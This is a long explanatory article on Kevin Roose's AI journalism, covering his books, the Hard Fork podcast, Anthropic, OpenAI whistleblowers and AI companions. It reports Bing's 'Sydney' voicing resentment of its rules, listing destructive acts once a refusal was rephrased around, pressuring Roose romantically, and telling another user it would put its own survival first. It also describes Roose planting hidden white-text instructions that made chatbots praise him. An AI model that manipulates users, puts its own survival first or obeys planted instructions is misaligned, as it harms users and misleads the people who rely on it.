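# Kevin Roose's reporting on AI, AI risk and the frontier labs

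## Roose's career, early views on AI and the Hard Fork podcast

Kevin Roose is an American journalist who covers artificial intelligence and the companies that build it. He was a technology columnist at The New York Times from 2017 until August 2026. He now writes for The Atlantic and hosts the podcast Machine Gods with Casey Newton, the founder of the technology newsletter Platformer. Many readers first came across him in February 2023, when he published a disturbing two-hour conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot. By then he had been reporting on AI for several years, with more immediate and more mundane dangers in mind than the ones he writes about today.

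A large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. In an early 2023 radio interview, WNYC's *What ChatGPT Says About Our Future with AI*, Roose compared it to a phone's autocomplete and asked listeners to imagine billions of web pages thrown into a blender. He used the comparison to explain why ChatGPT at the time could write a decent essay on Huckleberry Finn but get a simple sum wrong. It continued the sum as it would continue a sentence, without calculating anything.

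Frontier labs are the companies that build the most capable models, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do almost all the mental work a person can, though there is no agreed test for it. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. A "doomer" is someone who thinks AI may well cause catastrophe; the word is informal and often mocking.

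### From Wall Street to the technology column

Before he covered AI, Roose wrote about religion and banking. As a sophomore at Brown University he spent a semester undercover at Liberty University, an evangelical college in Virginia, and wrote his first book about it. The book impressed Floyd Norris, a financial columnist at the Times. In *Leaving The Times* (June 2026), Roose recalled Norris telling him over lunch in 2010 that business reporting was underrated and journalism school probably overrated. Roose joined the paper in 2011 to cover investment banks for DealBook, its Wall Street desk. His second book, *Young Money*, followed eight junior bankers through their first years after the 2008 crash.

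He then left for New York magazine, where he was a columnist, and he hosted and produced "Real Future", a documentary television series on technology. He returned to the Times as a columnist in 2017, according to Roush (2026) in *Tech columnist Roose departing NY Times*.

### Rabbit Hole

Roose's first big AI story was about YouTube's recommendation algorithm, which most people would not have called AI. When he asked online extremists how they had come to their views, they kept naming YouTube. He said in WRAL TechWire's *Unraveling YouTube's 'rabbit hole' recommendation algorithm* (2019) that AI was "the core of YouTube and no one knows how it works", and he found the company's executives cagey about it. One young man, Caleb Cain, gave the Times four years of his viewing history, which Roose used to trace Cain's move from mild support for Barack Obama to belief in racist far-right conspiracy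 theories.

Cain's story became the first three episodes of *Rabbit Hole*, an eight-part audio series that Roose hosted in 2020 and that was a finalist for a Peabody Award. YouTube's engineers designed its recommendation algorithm to keep people on the site for as long as possible. The series' central claim is that if angrier or stranger videos keep a viewer watching longer, the algorithm recommends more of them, whether or not anyone at the company wants that result. Roose interviewed a former YouTube engineer who had realized that the algorithm he helped build had effects he never intended. He also interviewed Susan Wojcicki, then the chief executive, who described her efforts against misinformation. Kevin Chang Barnum, who reviewed the series in Podcast Review's *On Rabbit Hole, Culture Wars and Algorithms Collide*, saw the interviews as a reminder that even the people who built YouTube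 could not fully control it.

The evidence is vivid, but it comes from one man's viewing history. That history shows the order in which he watched his videos, but not what he would have looked for without the recommendations or how many other viewers took the same path. The question was still open in 2020, when the journalism review CJR put it to a panel of experts that included Roose. Even so, the series contains an idea that matters for his later writing, which is that people can build a system to pursue a simple goal and the system can do harm they neither planned nor fully understand.

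### Futureproof

Roose's third book, *Futureproof: 9 Rules for Humans in the Age of Automation*, came out in March 2021. He has traced it to a trip to the World Economic Forum at Davos in 2018 or 2019. He said in Tech'ed Up's *"Futureproof" • Kevin Roose* that executives talked on panels about AI empowering workers, but that over dinner and in hotel lobbies the same executives talked about getting rid of workers in customer service, accounts payable and the back office.

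In *Futureproof*, Roose argues that AI takes over some of the tasks in an occupation but seldom eliminates the whole occupation. A doctor who spends the day reading scans, for example, will have to spend it doing something else. He thinks no job is inherently robot-proof and that office workers with degrees are more exposed than they suppose. He admits that he began his research assuming the biggest threat would come from science-fiction machines that outthink and enslave people. He came to believe that the much bigger danger in the near term was what he called "boring bots", cheap programs that process bills, prepare accounts and forecast sales.

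He worried about these programs partly because they were bad. He borrowed the term "so-so automation" from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo for technology that is just good enough to replace workers but not good enough to make the economy much more productive. Earlier waves of machinery also destroyed jobs, but they were so productive that new industries grew up and hired the displaced workers. An automated phone line that callers dislike removes jobs without bringing such growth. Roose also warned companies against trusting software too far, which he likened to letting an army of chimpanzees loose in the office. His examples include a T-shirt seller whose slogan generator began offering shirts that encouraged violence against women, and a trading firm that lost $440 million in under an hour because of a badly installed automated system.

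He advised readers to move towards work that is "surprising, social, and scarce". Work is surprising if it is chaotic, like teaching kindergarten. It is social if it meets people's emotional needs, as a nurse or a good bartender does. It is scarce if it takes rare skill, or if the stakes are so high that people insist on a human, as they do when they dial 911. Roose told Brown Alumni Magazine (*The AI Guy*, 2021) that changes he had predicted for five to ten years out were happening in 2020, during the pandemic, and that he had to go back into the manuscript before publication.

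Mike Jakeman, who reviewed the book in *Battling the bots* (strategy+business, 2021), liked its account of the problem better than its advice. He thought the advice to slow down, reject hustle culture and take the scenic route to work came from privileged people and suited fortunate ones, since plenty of people hustle to pay the rent. The criticism is fair, because the first half of the book is about what employers do to workers, while the second half is mostly advice on how workers should adjust.

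Jakeman also recorded that Roose called himself a "suboptimist" at the time. On a scale from 1 (no worry) to 10 (certainty that an AI apocalypse was coming), Roose put himself at "a 2 or a 3" about the technology and "an 8.5 or a 9" about the people behind it. He feared that executives would use ordinary software greedily or carelessly, and hardly worried about an AI escaping everyone's control.

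### The view on the eve of ChatGPT

By August 2022, the technology itself had begun to impress Roose. His column that month, *We Need to Talk About How Good A.I. Is Getting* (Roose, 2022), described days spent with DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, and discussed it alongside DeepMind's work on protein structures and the writing of GPT-3, a large language model. He also reported a forecast from Ajeya Cotra, who studied AI risk at the funder Open Philanthropy. She put the chance of "transformational" AI by 2036 at 35 percent, up from 15 percent two years earlier. The term meant AI able to do such things as eliminate most white-collar knowledge jobs.

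Roose did not endorse the number. He asked readers only to pay closer attention, not to side with the sceptics or the enthusiasts. The harms he named himself were an internet filled with synthetic text and pictures, bots that pass for people, and propaganda on a vast scale. He wanted politicians to learn how the models worked, companies to stop playing down the risks, and engineers to go around their bosses to policymakers and the press if the companies refused. He also wanted journalists, himself included, to stop comparing AI to Skynet and HAL 9000, the murderous computers of film. He mentioned extinction only to say that politicians need not stoke fears of it.

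Even this column drew a charge of hype the day it appeared. In *Let's tap the brakes on this AI hype*, Dave Karpf complained that technology journalists had convinced themselves the future was about to arrive. He conceded that the breakthroughs in language models were real, unlike those that promoters had claimed for cryptocurrency and the metaverse.

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and Roose called it "the best AI chatbot ever released to the general public" in *The brilliance and weirdness of ChatGPT* (2022). He was still at ease with it on WNYC a few weeks before the Bing episode. He told parents and teachers that schools should teach with ChatGPT rather than ban it, and said he used it to rehearse difficult conversations with friends. But he also remarked on how easily people start to trust a system that gives them good answers.

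### Hard Fork

Roose and Newton first pitched the podcast that made Roose a leading voice on AI in 2021, as a show about the metaverse, meme stocks and a new internet built on the blockchain. It was to have three hosts and be called "Not Gonna Make It", a piece of cryptocurrency slang. The Times turned it down. Then Kara Swisher, a well-known technology journalist, left her own Times podcast, and the paper had an empty feed to fill. The show launched there in October 2022 as *Hard Fork*, another crypto term. Early reviewers mostly complained about finding the new hosts in Swisher's feed.

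Crypto was already in decline, and one of the first episodes covered the collapse of the exchange FTX. In *What was Hard Fork?*, Newton (2026) wrote that he was still haunted by the thought that FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, might have come on the show and charmed the hosts if they had started it slightly sooner. Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter gave them their first run of news, and ChatGPT followed within weeks. Roose had written a book on AI and had sources in the industry. As the audience grew, he and Newton decided to cover AI almost exclusively.

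After *Rabbit Hole*, Roose listened to every podcast in the iTunes top 100 to work out why they succeeded. He concluded that the best were loose conversations between people who clearly liked each other, which is why *Hard Fork* had two hosts. Newton had been a reporter at The Verge and had a background in improvised comedy. Roose thought the two disagreed just enough to stay interesting. They made about 200 episodes in nearly four years, mixing news, jokes and interviews. By June 2026 they had interviewed Sam Altman of OpenAI twice, Dario Amodei of Anthropic twice and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind three times. That month Roose announced that he would leave the Times in August because he and Newton wanted to own what they made. The last episode of *Hard Fork* came out in September, a little later than he had planned.

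The second Amodei interview, which the Times released in February 2025 as *Anthropic's C.E.O. Dario Amodei on Surviving the A.I. Endgame*, is a good example of how the hosts question a lab leader about risk. They draw him out more than they cross-examine him. They began with Anthropic's newly released model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then moved on to the AI race with China and the difficulty of reducing the risks. They also asked Amodei for his hopes and fears over the next two years, a period short enough for listeners to check his answers. The Times promoted the episode with a warning from Amodei, who runs one of the companies in the race: "I'm just worried that it'll be a shock to people when it happens." After the interview, the hosts drew news stories out of a hat for a comic segment called HatGPT.

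### Conflicts of interest and the charge of closeness

Both hosts had ties to the companies they covered. Roose worked for the Times, which published the podcast and, at the end of 2023, sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that they had used its articles without permission to train large language models. The hosts discussed the suit soon afterwards in the episode *The Times Sues OpenAI + A Debate Over iMessage*. Newton discloses at the top of his columns that his fiancé works at Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI.

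The lawsuit took over the start of their second Altman interview, held before a live audience in San Francisco in June 2025. Altman and his chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, walked on before the hosts had finished their introduction. According to The American Bazaar, Altman soon asked whether the hosts would bring up the lawsuit, in which "you sue us because you don't like user privacy." He was angry that a court order, prompted by the news organisations' lawsuits, made OpenAI keep users' chat logs indefinitely. PC Gamer's *OpenAI execs whine about the New York Times lawsuit* reported that one of the hosts replied that it must be hard when someone uses your data in a way you don't want. Newton's own account, Platformer's *Sam Altman upstages the critics*, noted that he and Roose had both written critically about OpenAI since Altman's first appearance, which came two days before the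 company's board briefly fired him.

Critics were less concerned with the hosts' declared conflicts than with their general cosiness with the subject they covered. In *Why I stopped listening to Hard Fork*, published in October 2025, the researcher Max Long wrote that he had learned a lot from the show at first. Over time he heard it drift into boosterism and an unshakeable confidence that AGI was imminent and would be good for humanity. He acknowledged that the hosts mocked AI "slop" and challenged the most outrageous corporate claims. But they seemed to him "simply too close to, or even too invested in, their subject matter", and he thought they never took the intellectual, ethical and environmental harms of AI seriously.

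A better-known publication, the technology-criticism newsletter Disconnect, had criticized Newton. Its article *Dismissing critics has "real and dangerous" consequences* says that Newton keeps a file of stories to prove that AI is already changing the world, but that nearly all of them are flattering and many do not say what he thinks they say. The sports and culture site Defector criticized Roose's columns in *If Kevin Roose Was ChatGPT With A Spray-On Beard, Could Anyone Tell?*, which calls him credulous and insults him in many other ways.

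Long conflates believing that AGI is close with welcoming it. Someone may believe it is close and be frightened by it, and Roose had publicly expressed distrust of the people building AI well before *Hard Fork* existed. Long's point about Roose's closeness to the labs is harder to answer. The show has had the heads of three frontier labs on seven times and needs them to keep coming back. Roose was also using insiders at the same three companies as sources for his next book, which he says is based on more than 150 interviews.

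In July 2025 the hosts answered their critics on the show. They played voice messages from several of them, including Brian Merchant, who writes the newsletter Blood in the Machine, and explained why they still thought their approach was right. In October 2026 they said they had "always resisted being doomer journalists", because journalism with room only for panic can leave people hopeless (*Casey Newton and Kevin Roose Launch 'Machine Gods' AI Podcast With NPR*, 2026). That answers critics who want more alarm, but it does little to address Long's wish for more doubt about what the companies say.

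In 2023, before most of this criticism, Roose defended podcasting on different grounds. He told Longform, a podcast about journalism, that print feels permanent, whereas on a podcast "we can change our minds" or tell listeners to ask again in a month. Long complained that in the July segment the hosts heard their critics out in a single sitting, then never returned to most of the points.

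## 2023: the Bing conversation and the Anthropic profile

Microsoft announced a new version of its Bing search engine, running on OpenAI's technology, on 7 February 2023. It included a chat window where a small group of testers could hold long conversations. Roose tried the search side first and loved it. He asked it to compare e-bikes and note which would fit in the trunk of his car, which he had never got a search engine to do, and he wrote a column announcing that Bing had replaced Google as his favourite. He changed his mind a week later and, in an interview with the Next Big Idea Club soon afterwards, called the reversal one of the biggest changes of opinion in his career.

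### Two hours with Sydney

On 14 February, after a Valentine's Day dinner with his wife, Roose talked with Bing's chatbot for two hours. The Times published his column about the conversation, *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (2023), on 16 February. It also published the full transcript, so readers can check his account.

Roose began by asking about the chatbot's name and rules. Microsoft's internal code name for it, Sydney, and its operating instructions had already leaked. The chatbot declined to give the name, then all but confirmed it when Roose guessed. He asked whether it would change any of its rules, and it said it trusted the Bing team. When he asked what it would most like to see, it chose the Northern Lights.

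Roose then brought up the "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the part of the psyche that people repress. The chatbot summarized Jung and said it was only a chat mode, but that maybe it had a shadow self after all. Roose told it to tap into that feeling and be "as unfiltered as possible". The chatbot first warned that this was not the real Sydney, only an experiment. In the lines that made the conversation famous, it then said it was tired of its rules and of the Bing team's control, and that it wanted to be free, powerful and alive.

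Roose asked what destructive acts the shadow self might enjoy. The chatbot wrote a list, but a stock refusal replaced it. When he rephrased the question as a pure hypothetical, the chatbot listed wiping Bing's databases, hacking websites, and running fake accounts to bully and scam people, and this time the list stayed on the screen. He asked for something more extreme, and it had mentioned a deadly virus and stolen nuclear codes when a safety filter deleted the message. It then asked to change the subject. Roose urged it "as a friend" to keep going, and it called him pushy and manipulative and told him to go away. After they made up, it told him funny stories about three of its makers, Alice, Bob and Carol. It had almost certainly invented them, since those are the stock names in computer science examples.

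About halfway through, the chatbot told Roose its secret, which was that its name was Sydney and it was in love with him. He spent much of the next hour trying to change the subject. When he mentioned his marriage, it told him that he and his wife did not love each other and that their Valentine's dinner had been boring. He asked about films and programming languages, but it kept returning to love. When he asked for help buying a rake, it gave him several paragraphs of sensible advice and then began declaring its love again.

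### What Roose made of it

Roose wrote that the chatbot was not ready for human contact, or that perhaps humans were not ready for it. He had trouble sleeping. He no longer believed that factual errors were the biggest problem with these models. He worried that the models would learn to influence their users, "sometimes persuading them to act in destructive and harmful ways", and might eventually be able to do dangerous things themselves. In the Next Big Idea Club interview, he imagined such a system egging on someone who was lonely, depressed or violent.

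This was a change from the workplace worries of *Futureproof* and a return to the theme of *Rabbit Hole*, though this time the machine could argue with its user.

Roose was firm that Sydney was not sentient. He had rolled his eyes in 2022 when Google fired the engineer Blake Lemoine, who had claimed that one of its models was sentient. He reminded readers that Bing could talk about hacking and viruses but could not act on either. But he also wrote that Sydney seemed like a moody teenager trapped inside a second-rate search engine, and a reader could easily remember that description and forget the caveat. According to the Next Big Idea Club's introduction to his interview, the transcript left many people wondering whether Sydney was sentient.

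### How a language model produces such a persona

A language model writes each reply as a continuation of the conversation so far. That text starts with instructions from the company, which the user never sees, followed by the user's messages and the model's own replies in turn. Mikhail Parakhin, a Microsoft executive, described Bing as trying to produce the "highest probability continuation of the string", in a remark that the programmer and blogger Simon Willison recorded. If the conversation has already established a character with grievances, the most likely continuation is that character expressing more of them.

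McGregor (2023) compared the conversation to improvised comedy in *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv*, written for the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms from AI. Improvisers follow a rule called "Yes, and", which means they accept whatever their partner has just made up and add to it. Microsoft's hidden instructions set the scene by telling the model that it was Sydney, should be positive and entertaining, and must keep that name secret. Roose then gave the character a dark hidden side, and the model built on it.

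McGregor's account also covers the disappearing messages. A separate program apparently monitored the conversation and replaced dangerous replies with a refusal. McGregor supposed that the refusal then became part of the text the model was continuing. The model would carry on as if it had just refused, which would explain why Sydney suddenly tried to change the subject to something nicer. Each time Roose pushed further, the refusal would have had less influence on the replies.

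The transcript supports this reading in small ways. When Roose wrote that it was unfair of the engineers to hide their real names, Bing began by agreeing and built up to accusing them of lying. When he suggested the engineers were scared that Bing would become too powerful and betray them, it repeated his sentence almost word for word.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), a paper by Murray Shanahan and colleagues, applies the same idea to a different Bing exchange, in which the chatbot told a user named Marvin von Hagen that it would probably choose its own survival over his. The paper argues that a model playing a human-like character will give that character human attributes, including the instinct to survive, so the model itself need not have any wish to survive. The paper is mainly about models that have not yet been trained further on human feedback, and it acknowledges that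 the role-play description may fit less well after that training.

### Did Roose lead it there?

The most hostile response came from the technology publication Pirate Wires (2023), which called the conversation "dishonest in its framing and execution" and perhaps the most notable piece of AI hysteria of all time. McGregor was more polite but also put much of the responsibility on Roose, arguing that Microsoft created Sydney and Roose turned it into "Sydney noir".

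Calling the column dishonest is too strong. Roose wrote in it that he had pushed the chatbot out of its comfort zone and that most people would never use it as he had, and Pirate Wires itself accepted that the transcript looked authentic and complete. But the column does mislead on one point, when it says the chatbot's declaration of love came "out of nowhere". In the transcript, Roose had just written "i trust you and i like you!" and then asked for a secret that the chatbot had never told anyone, so a confession was a fairly natural reply. It is harder to blame him for the hour of pleading that followed, since he kept asking the chatbot to stop.

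Roose accepted part of the criticism. He told the Next Big Idea Club that some experts had asked him what he expected after questioning a chatbot about its shadow self, and he counted that among the satisfying answers. He was still bothered that Microsoft could not explain why it had happened, which Kevin Scott, the company's chief technology officer, had told him directly. McGregor's claim that the hidden rules, the earlier messages or the statistics of human speech can explain every reply does not fully address this concern. Almost any reply would fit one of those three explanations, and Microsoft could not have used them to predict that its search engine might attack a user's marriage.

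Other testers also got strange results, and with less effort. Matt O'Brien, a technology reporter, asked Bing whether Microsoft should shut it down because of its inaccuracies, according to an NPR report carried by LAist. The bot became hostile and eventually compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, according to WHYY's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some 'crazy and unhinged things'*. Pringle (2023), in *'I want to be alive 😈'*, reported that earlier the same week Bing had insisted to testers that the year was 2022 and told them to change their attitude when they corrected it. The timeline in Willison's *Notes from Bing Chat* lists articles from 14 and 15 February about Bing's threats and meltdowns, before Roose published his account.

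So Bing was unstable whether or not anyone mentioned Jung. But most of those other clashes were quarrels, and they do not show that it would have professed love to a user who had not first coaxed it into confiding in them.

### Microsoft shortens the conversations

Microsoft had begun to explain Bing Chat's behavior the night before Roose's column came out. In a post that GeekWire reported, it traced the problems to sessions of 15 or more questions. Windows Central's *Microsoft explains Bing Chat's bizarre behavior* lists the two causes Microsoft gave: long chats confused the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes copied the user's tone. Both causes fit the improv account well.

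Scott told Roose that the conversation was "part of the learning process" and that nobody could have discovered such things in the lab. *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing have OpenAI and Microsoft* (Mollman, 2023) also quotes Scott as saying that the further a user teases a model down "a hallucinatory path", the further it gets from reality.

Within days Microsoft capped chats at five turns per session and 50 per day, a turn being one question and one answer. After five turns users had to clear the conversation and start again. Microsoft justified the limits in its notice *The new Bing & Edge* by saying that most people found what they wanted within five turns and only about 1 percent of conversations had 50 or more messages. It later raised the session limit to six turns, said it intended to raise it further, and added a switch between precise, balanced and creative answers.

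The cap was crude but sensible. It prevented the long conversations in which a persona like Sydney builds up, without changing the model. People who had liked Sydney put some of the blame on Roose, including internet trolls who accused him of killing their girlfriend. According to the Podcast Addict description of a *Hard Fork* episode a year later, chatbots had not been the same since.

### "I hate Kevin Roose"

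For months after the episode, readers sent Roose screenshots of later chatbots giving hostile replies when his name came up. More than a year after Sydney, a user asked a version of Meta's Llama 3, which had no connection to Bing, how it felt about Roose. It produced a rant of several paragraphs that ended "I hate Kevin Roose", according to a passage that Longreads excerpted.

In *How Do You Change a Chatbot's Mind?*, an August 2024 Times column, Roose investigated why chatbots wrote hostile things about him. He theorized that the models had trained on the many articles about Sydney and had learned to associate his name with a chatbot's downfall. "In other words, they saw me as a threat," he wrote. The learned association is plausible, though screenshots from readers cannot prove it, and it doesn't require the models to see him as a threat. A program that continues text will write hostile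 things about Roose if hostile things usually appear near his name, just as Bing wrote dark things after dark questions.

He then tried to repair his reputation. Experts advised him to get flattering facts about himself on sites that chatbots use as sources. On his own website he added white text, invisible to visitors, and instructions in code telling AI models to speak well of him. The Decoder's *New York Times writer exposes how AI models can be fooled* reports that within days they were praising him and leaving out the old coverage unless someone asked about it. Roose admitted that this might have been coincidence. As a test, however, he had also included in the hidden text a claim that he had won a Nobel Peace Prize for building orphanages on the moon. ChatGPT repeated the claim, though it labelled it as a joke, so at least one system had processed the hidden text.

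Harrison Dupré wrote in *Shady Firms Say They're Already Manipulating Chatbots to Say Nice Things* that companies were by then selling this kind of service to brands. Roose, who had feared in 2023 that chatbots would manipulate people, had now found that people could easily manipulate chatbots. He asked why anyone would trust such systems with an important task.

### Inside Anthropic

In July 2023 the Times published Roose's profile of Anthropic. He visited the company and talked to its staff, including chief executive Dario Amodei and co-founder Ben Mann. He found dread in many of the conversations. Roose compared himself to a food writer at a fashionable new restaurant whose kitchen staff want to talk only about food poisoning. Willison (2023) quoted the passage on his blog.

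Roose traced much of this dread to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and that has funded and staffed much work on AI risk. Some employees talked about "x-risk", short for existential risk, or wore clothing from the movement's conferences. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, was married to Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, a large funder in the movement. An Open Philanthropy programme officer sat on Anthropic's board. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, who had also personally invested in Anthropic.

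Anthropic meant its chatbot, Claude, to show that a lab could act on this worry by building a safer product. It gave Claude a written list of principles, or "constitution", drawn partly from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. A second model then assessed how well Claude followed the principles and corrected it.

Mann was much more optimistic than his colleagues. He was "blown away" by Claude when he first talked to it, expected language models to do far more good than harm, and hoped that labs would start competing over whose model was safest.

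Roose found the company's anxiety reassuring and left feeling that "maybe tech could use a little more doomerism". He wondered how much election interference and extremism the world might have avoided if the founders of the previous generation of start-ups had worried this much about their own products. His reaction is understandable from the reporter who had made *Rabbit Hole*, but he was judging the character of the people in charge, and the sceptics were questioning more than their character.

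### Is the fear a sales pitch?

Roose told his readers that some of those sceptics thought AI labs exaggerated the danger to sell their products, since a chatbot that might end humanity would seem very capable. He also reported that, according to a leaked fundraising document, Anthropic was seeking as much as $5 billion to train a model ten times as capable as the best then available. This raised the question of why a company so afraid of powerful AI would build it.

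Amodei gave Roose three answers. First, Anthropic's researchers needed powerful models to study what goes wrong with them, and if careful companies never released anything, the public would use models from careless ones. Second, the technical advances that make a model dangerous can also make it safer. For example, a better grasp of language helps Claude notice that it is breaking its own rules. Third, if everyone with a conscience refused to build AI, only people without one would build it.

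Roose balked at the third answer. It sounded to him like the argument that only a good guy with a gun can stop a bad guy with one, and it depended on Anthropic's motives staying pure when safety began to lose it customers. He was right to question it. But all three answers defend the decision to build AI, and none addresses whether frightening talk about it also helps raise money. Roose's evidence from inside the company suggests that the staff meant what they said, but people can also profit from warnings they sincerely believe.

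Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, raised the objection again in the Times in a June 2026 opinion piece. He accused the labs of "doom trolling", his term for frightening the public about their own products. In *Dear AI Companies*, a blog post about the piece, he imagines Ford warning that its pickup trucks may soon burst into flames and adding that it can do nothing while less careful carmakers exist. He argues that if the labs believe their products could cause catastrophe, they must stop building them and try to stop everyone else. If they don't believe it, he says, they are making millions of people anxious to enrich a few shareholders.

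In his third answer, Amodei tries to avoid both by saying that he believes in the danger but thinks quitting would leave the field to worse people. Newport rejects that reasoning. In the PBS interview *Doom Trolling* (2026), he said that no principle of product safety lets a company sell something harmful because another country will sell it too. This is a serious objection to what the labs do, but it does not show that they are pretending to be afraid.

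Newport was more tentative about motive in the interview than his dilemma suggests. He thought alarm might make a company look important, attract engineers or lead to rules only big firms could afford to follow. But he thought Silicon Valley's culture mattered most, because people there find it normal to say machines may replace humanity. If he is right, many people there believe it.

His best evidence that the companies' message was calculated is its timing. Around the time that OpenAI and Anthropic began talking to bankers about selling shares to the public, he said, their leaders softened their predictions of mass white-collar job losses. They then talked more about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all mental tasks. The companies seem to have adjusted their message to their audience. But this fits poorly with the simplest version of the marketing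 theory, because a company that believed fear attracted investors would have had little reason to soften its predictions at that point.

In May 2023, two months before the Anthropic profile, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and most of the major figures in AI signed it, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*. Nine months earlier, Roose's column on AI's progress had barely mentioned extinction. The objection that such warnings are marketing fits some signatories much better than others. It fits Geoffrey Hinton poorly, since he had just left Google so that he could speak freely about the risks of a technology built on his research, as Fortune (2026) recounts.

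In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, and he was back in charge within days. Roose had asked in the Anthropic profile whether a lab's good intentions could survive a commercial race, and Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly because they thought its intentions had not. Altman's return was discouraging evidence, because the board had the formal power to remove him but could not keep him out. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, resigned the following May amid disputes over how much priority the company gave to safety.

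## 2024 to mid-2026: the argument that powerful AI is coming soon

Sutskever was one of several people worried about safety who left OpenAI in the spring of 2024. On 4 June the Times published Roose's story *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a "Reckless" Race for Dominance*, about a group of nine current and former employees. His main source was Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned in April and whose job had included forecasting AI progress. Roose (2024) reported that Kokotajlo put the chance of AGI by 2027 at 50 percent and the chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70 percent.

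Readers had no way to check either number, but they could learn more from a smaller allegation. Kokotajlo said that in 2022 Microsoft had tested a version of Bing in India, using an early form of OpenAI's GPT-4, without approval from the safety board the two companies shared. He said the board learned of the tests from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users. A Microsoft spokesman denied the allegation. Newton, writing the same day in Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, cited the denial and thought the group's charges thin. Microsoft then looked again and confirmed that it had run a small test with the model before the board reviewed it. So Roose had documented a real lapse in a safety procedure, one that came before his own encounter with Sydney.

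Kokotajlo's case also counts against the theory that fear of AI is a sales pitch. He refused to sign a promise not to criticize OpenAI, although he expected this might cost him shares worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. In the group's open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2024) asked AI companies to drop such agreements and let staff raise concerns anonymously. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus backed the letter's four recommendations in *Passing along this scoop from Kevin Roose*, but within a year he was among Roose's harshest critics.

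### AI companions and a teenager's death

A month before the OpenAI story, Roose had published a much more positive column, *Meet My A.I. Friends*. He had spent a month talking to 18 characters, including a therapist, a fitness guru and a trial lawyer, that he created on six companion apps. He expected the friendships to feel hollow but came away convinced that they had some value for some people. He suggested that shy users might practise conversation with AI companions as pilots practise in flight simulators. He disliked the apps that sold sexual pictures to lonely customers, and worried that some people would miss out on human relationships. But he cited a Stanford study in which a few users said their companions had talked them out of suicide or self-harm.

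One of the six apps was Character.AI. In October he wrote a column about Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who had died by suicide in February after months of talking to one of its chatbots. The Star reprinted the column as *Can AI be blamed for a teen's suicide?* (2024). The chatbot played a character from *Game of Thrones*. Setzer knew it was not a person, but he became deeply attached to it. When he told it about suicidal thoughts, it objected in character. The app did not yet direct users to a crisis line.

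Roose tested the app himself and had similar conversations about depression and self-harm without setting off any warning. Character.AI accepted users from the age of 13 in the United States but had no safety features specifically for minors and no parental controls. It promised to add some after he asked for comment. His evidence that the company had neglected safeguards is strong. He was more careful about whether the chatbot caused Setzer's death, as his mother alleged in a lawsuit. Roose wrote that adolescents' mental health problems rarely have a single cause, and reported the company's finding that someone, presumably Setzer, had edited some of the more sexual replies.

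In 2023 Roose had imagined a chatbot egging on someone lonely or depressed. The Setzer case was close to what he had feared, and it involved a fairly ordinary language model. It also resembled the OpenAI story in that Noam Shazeer, a founder of Character.AI, had said he wanted to push the technology ahead fast, "not in five years, when we solve all the problems".

### "Powerful A.I. Is Coming. We're Not Ready."

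Roose set out his own position on 14 March 2025, in the column *Powerful A.I. Is Coming. We're Not Ready.* It opens with eight statements of belief, which readers can also find in a reprint, the Oman Observer's *AI will soon be smarter than humans*:

1. AI systems have begun to surpass people in several fields, including mathematics, coding and medical diagnosis, and they improve every day.
2. One or more companies will claim to have created AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027 but possibly in 2025.
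3. People will then argue about whether it is "real" AGI, but this mostly won't matter, because humans will be losing their monopoly on human-level intelligence either way.
4. Over the next decade powerful AI will generate trillions of dollars and shift political and military power towards the countries that control it.
5. Most people and institutions are unprepared even for existing AI, and no level of government has a realistic plan.
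6. Hardened sceptics are wrong on the merits and give people a false sense of security.
7. Whether AGI turns out to be great or terrible, which it may be too early to say, it raises questions nobody can yet answer.
8. The time to start preparing is now.

The second statement is a forecast about what companies will say, so it would come true if a company announced that it had built AGI, even if its model didn't qualify. Roose also expected AGI itself to arrive, but he mentioned this only in passing, much later in the column, where he wrote that people should prepare even if AGI came "a decade later than I expect — in 2036, rather than 2026". AGIRecord's *Kevin Roose*, an entry on a website that tracks AGI predictions, quotes the two forecasts together and logs a single "predicted arrival" of 2026. That date fairly represents the later remark but not the forecast about companies, which allows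 until the end of 2027 and doesn't require AGI to arrive at all.

### Why he had changed his mind

Roose said he used to scoff at the idea of AGI. His first reason for taking it seriously was that the people closest to the technology were the most worried about how fast it was improving. When he covered social media in 2010, nobody inside Twitter or Pinterest was warning that their apps might cause chaos. Now Hassabis put AGI three to five years away, and Amodei had told him that AI systems smarter than people at almost everything were a year or two off. Roose conceded that executives profit from such talk, but said independent experts agreed with them, naming Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ben Buchanan, a former AI adviser to the Biden administration.

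Outsiders have less of a conflict of interest than people on the companies' payroll, but they too depend heavily on what the labs disclose. Roose was also weighing these claims in San Francisco, where, by his own account, he met people every week who told him that enormous change was imminent.

His second reason was that the models had improved. He pointed to "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. On AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition, OpenAI's ordinary model GPT-4o scored 9 percent, and its reasoning model o1 scored 74 percent a few months later. Programmers told him that AI now wrote most of their code. A partner at the start-up investor Y Combinator said that a quarter of its latest companies were using AI to write nearly all their code.

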